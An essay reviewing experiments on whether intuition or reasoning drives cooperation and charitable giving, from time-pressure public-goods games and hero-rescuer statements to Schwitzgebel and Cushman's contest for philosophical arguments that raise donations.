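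Defenders of the hypothesis have tried to get people to meet the deadline. Isler, Maule and Starmer, in *Improved tests support the social heuristics hypothesis*, used a procedure meant to do this and found that time pressure increased cooperation. But Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, found the effect only when they presented the game as a competition, not when they presented it in the usual way. Ten seconds may also be too long to test an impulse, especially since people in the earlier experiments could study the instructions for as long as they liked before the clock started. In the experiment in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, the time limit also applied to the instructions, and people in a hurry cooperated less.

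Pooling the experiments has not ended the disagreement, but it has made a large effect unlikely. In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, Rand combined 67 studies and concluded that intuition favors cooperation. But in the studies that used time pressure, the difference was only 1.3 percentage points when all participants were included. In *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues combined 82 experiments with 29,087 participants. They also found a positive effect, but it came entirely from six experiments in which researchers asked people to rely on emotion instead of reason. Without those six, they found no effect. Participants may well have taken the instruction as a hint to be kind, so those six experiments are weak evidence of what people do without such a prompt.

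People's impulses may also differ. In *Spontaneous cooperation for prosocials, but not for proselfs*, people who generally care how others fare cooperated more when they decided faster, while selfish people did not. Participants chose their own pace, so speed may not have caused the extra cooperation. It is still plausible that generous people are more inclined to help on impulse.

### Is paying into a pool altruism?

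We would have learned little about compassion even from a clear result. Batson's students watched Elaine receive what they took to be electric shocks, whereas Rand's students all started with the same $4, so they had no reason to think that anyone in their group needed help.

People may pay into a pool because they think it fair to do their share, or because they like to see the money double. In *Explaining human altruism*, Vlerick (2020) notes that players in such games tend to behave much as people in their society usually do, so many of them may be following a social norm. Others contribute because they mistakenly think it will make them the most money, which isn't altruism. More than a third of the participants in the large replication failed questions about which contributions would earn the most for themselves and for the group.

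Rand's hypothesis is also compatible with egoism. If he is right, people cooperate on impulse because cooperating has usually benefited them. A habit that began in self-interest can turn into real concern for others, but we can't tell from the game whether it has.

The dictator game is a simpler test. One player receives some money and may share it with a stranger, who can do nothing in return. *Altruism, fast and slow* (2020) combines 22 studies with more than 12,000 participants and concludes that encouraging people to rely on intuition has almost no effect on what they give. The researchers also ran a new experiment to test whether intuition makes some people more generous and others less, so that the effects cancel out, and they found little sign of this.

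In two experiments with 304 adults, Teoh and Hutcherson (2022), in *The Games We Play*, tracked which information people looked for before choosing. People set different priorities when giving than when cooperating, particularly under time pressure, so results from one kind of game may not apply to the other. A hurried decision may also depend on what a person had time to look at, not only on an impulse they already had.

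Valerio Capraro reached a different conclusion in a broader review, *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (2023). He thinks intuition mainly favors self-preservation. On his account, people instinctively avoid getting hurt, avoid hurting others (especially when doing so could endanger themselves), and dislike having less than others. These reactions are neither especially generous nor especially greedy. If he is right, it is harder to explain why some people jump into rivers to save strangers.

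### Rescuers who say they didn't think

The Carnegie Hero Fund gives medals to civilians in the United States and Canada who risk their lives to an extraordinary degree to save others. In *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought* (2014), Rand and Ziv Epstein collected statements that 51 recipients had made in published interviews. They asked hundreds of people to judge whether each statement described an intuitive or a deliberate decision.

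The judges found the rescuers' decisions overwhelmingly intuitive, about as intuitive as those in statements the researchers had picked as clear examples of intuition. This was true even when the rescuers seem to have had time to think first. Software that analyzes word use gave similar results. One rescuer, a student who had freed an elderly woman from a car during a flash flood, said she was thankful that she had been able to act and not think about it.

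These statements can't show that people's usual impulse is to help, because the fund doesn't give medals to people who stayed on the bank, whether they froze or thought it over and decided against going in. Even if most people's first impulse were to save themselves, the medals would still go to the minority whose impulse was to help. To learn how common that impulse is, researchers would need to interview bystanders as well.

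The statements are also uncertain evidence of what the rescuers were thinking. People often can't say how they reached a judgment, and a rescuer who speaks to a reporter afterwards is remembering a few frightening seconds. Rescuers also have reason to leave out any hesitation. A swimmer may sensibly look at the current and judge that he will probably survive, but admitting this sounds less heroic than saying "I just jumped in." Jordan's experiments on uncalculating cooperation found that people put more trust in helpers who don't stop to check the cost to themselves.

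A quick decision can also draw on earlier thought. A lifeguard who dives in without hesitating may have practiced for years and decided long ago that lifeguards should do this. Sullenberger wasn't thinking about his passengers' lives while he landed his plane, but he had been trained to protect them.

Even taken at face value, the statements don't show that the rescuers acted without a reason. The student knew that a woman was trapped in a car and the water was rising, and that was her reason for going in. She apparently didn't weigh the woman's life against her own safety, or ask herself why a stranger's life should matter to her. Her case supports the modest claim, which both Hume and Kant could accept, that people can help, and help well, without first working out a justification.

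### A prize for a persuasive argument

Reasoning might still lead people to help when they feel no strong impulse, as when the person in need is far away. Vlerick thinks that it does, and that scientists who study the evolution of altruism often overlook this. But ethics professors, who spend their careers on moral arguments, apparently don't give much more than their colleagues. In a survey that Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, worked on, ethics professors who gave to charity at all reported giving about 3.7 percent of their income, while professors outside philosophy reported 3.6 percent.

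Schwitzgebel and two other philosophers, Christopher McVey and Joshua May, tested whether arguments lead people to give more. *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) describes an early version of the experiment. Some participants read an argument modeled on Singer's. Others read the true story of Mamtha, a ten-year-old whose family had to work off a debt in a sand mine until a charity helped free them. A third group read both, and a fourth read part of a middle school physics textbook. Every participant then had a one in ten chance of receiving $10 and decided how much of it they would give to charity. People who read the argument offered about $4, the same as people who read about physics. People who read the story offered about $1 more, and adding the argument to the story made no detectable difference.

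The argument may have been badly written. In 2019 Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered a $1,000 prize, half of it for the winner's chosen charity, for an argument that would do better. Entries had to be fairly dry, with little storytelling or emotion. Schwitzgebel writes in Nautilus that they received about a hundred entries and tried out 20 on some 2,500 people. They then tested the best five against the textbook passage, with about 335 readers for each argument. Readers of the textbook passage gave an average of $2.58 out of a possible $10, while the averages for the five arguments ranged from $3.32 to $3.98.

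Peter Singer and the philosopher Matthew Lindauer won by a small margin. They wrote about trachoma, an eye infection that can slowly blind untreated children. Their argument went roughly as follows.

1. A donation of $25 can prevent someone from going blind later in life.
2. To save your own child's sight, you would pay $25,000 or more if you could afford it.
3. The suffering of a child in a poor country matters more than one-thousandth as much as your own child's.
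4. So it is good to donate.

The argument is clever because it doesn't require parents to be impartial. Someone who cares 500 times as much about their own child as about a stranger's can accept it. The first premise is the weakest. Singer and Lindauer based the $25 on the estimated cost of treating an infection, but trachoma usually blinds people only after many infections, so one treatment may not save anyone's sight. But even if the true cost were $2,500, the argument would still work for anyone who thinks a stranger's child matters more than a tenth as much as their own.

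The trachoma argument's tone may also have helped. The argument that failed was that readers had a duty to give and that it was wrong not to, whereas the trachoma argument is only that giving is good. In a comment on the earlier results, Lindauer suggested that people may react badly to a text if they feel scolded. This fits Soares's view that guilt is a poor motivator, but the two arguments differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

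Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022) had less consistent results when they tried more stories and arguments, including successful ones from the contest. In the four experiments reported in *Engaging Charitable Giving*, every story tended to raise gifts by about $1, but only some of the arguments did. The stories and the effective arguments seemed to work by engaging readers' emotions, imagination and interest.

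### An argument against a photograph

In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga, Greene, Slovic, Singer and colleagues (2020) compared an argument for donating with the kind of emotional appeal charities often use. In the argument, they started from the child in the pond. They then said that we feel more for children nearby because our ancestors lived in small groups and distrusted outsiders, but that we don't have to act on this bias. The emotional appeal showed Aisha, a girl from Chad whom donations had helped. The researchers analyzed the answers of 975 American adults, who each had a chance to win $100 and said in advance how much of it they would donate.

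| What people read | Average gift out of $100 |
|---|---|
| No appeal | $35.66 |
| Argument | $41.83 |
| Photograph of Aisha | $45.51 |
| Photograph, then argument | $43.94 |
| Argument, then photograph | $47.40 |

A photograph followed by an argument did not work best, though Lindauer's group had expected it to, since people would first care and then see why they should. The differences among the four appeals were small enough to be due to chance. But the argument did not suppress the sympathy that the photograph aroused, despite an earlier finding, now in doubt, that analytic thought makes donors less generous to a single victim.

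The evidence for the argument's effect is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which test only for an increase and so reach statistical significance more easily. With the usual two-tailed test, one of their two analyses would no longer be significant. Also, both appeals opened with the same paragraph about children who lack safe water and suffer from malaria and cholera, while the comparison group read nothing. Some people may have given more because of that paragraph rather than the reasoning that followed.

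### Which arguments work?

In the largest study so far, Schwitzgebel and Cushman joined Kirstan Brodie and Jason Nemirow to have 8,982 people each read one of 90 arguments from the contest. According to *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, people gave more after reading arguments that mentioned children, said what a donation would achieve, or stressed that a small sum can do a lot of good. Arguments helped less when they answered objections, cited experts or religion, said that all people are equal, or appealed to the donor's own interest.

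The most useful features were mainly facts about need and cost. The moral premises that philosophers argue over, such as whether everyone counts equally, seem to have mattered less. But the researchers didn't write the arguments themselves, so they couldn't vary one feature at a time, and arguments that mentioned children often mentioned particular hardships too. A reader may also already believe that a stranger's child matters and only need to learn that $25 would help. In that case, the argument still depends on the moral premise, even though stating it doesn't raise more money.

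Vieira and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025. In their first experiment, a recipient's own story raised the most money, but a Singer-style argument and figures about a cash program also raised more than the control condition. Asking people to imagine themselves as a reasonable donor or as a suffering recipient also increased donations. But the size of the figures made little difference to donors.

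All these experiments measure what people do with a few dollars they have not yet won, minutes after reading a text. None of them shows whether anyone was still giving a year later. Lindauer's group suggests that arguments may have a more lasting effect than sad photographs, because someone who has changed their mind about what they owe to strangers might keep giving after the effect of a photograph has worn off. The growth of effective altruism suggests that this happens to some people. This is worth testing because a habit of giving matters much more than a single extra dollar.

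We also can't learn much from the experiments about people who don't care. In Lindauer's study, 81 percent of the people who read no appeal gave something, and none of the appeals raised that share above 87 percent. The appeals may have worked mainly on people who were already willing to give. Hume would expect this, since he thought that reasoning can direct a concern but can't create one. A rationalist could reply that these people already recognized a reason to help and came to see that it was stronger than they had thought. To decide between these views, researchers would need to argue with people who care about nobody, and even then a failure would show only that the argument they used didn't move those people.

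### A persuasive argument can be a bad one

The most successful of the 90 arguments raised an average of $4.88 per reader from about a hundred readers. It adapted the argument Lindauer's group had used and added that a $5 donation could save a life by buying a mosquito net. By GiveWell's estimate, saving a life with nets costs about a thousand times as much. We don't know how much the $5 claim increased donations, but a donor who gave because of it gave for a bad reason, even though the nets are still worth buying.

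Lindauer's group mentions a view on which an argument's power to motivate people should count in its favor, along with its validity and the truth of its premises. This makes sense for a charity choosing what to print on a leaflet, but less sense for someone who wants to know whether they ought to give. The Singer-style argument raised no more money than a physics textbook, and Mamtha's story raised more without arguing for anything, but these results don't affect whether the Singer-style argument is sound.

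The experiments on speed can't show whether giving is justified either. If people had turned out to give less when they stop to think, a sentimentalist could say that thinking had suppressed a good impulse, an egoist that people had come to their senses, and a rationalist that they had reasoned badly. All three could accept the same data, because they disagree about whether the students ought to have shared their $4.
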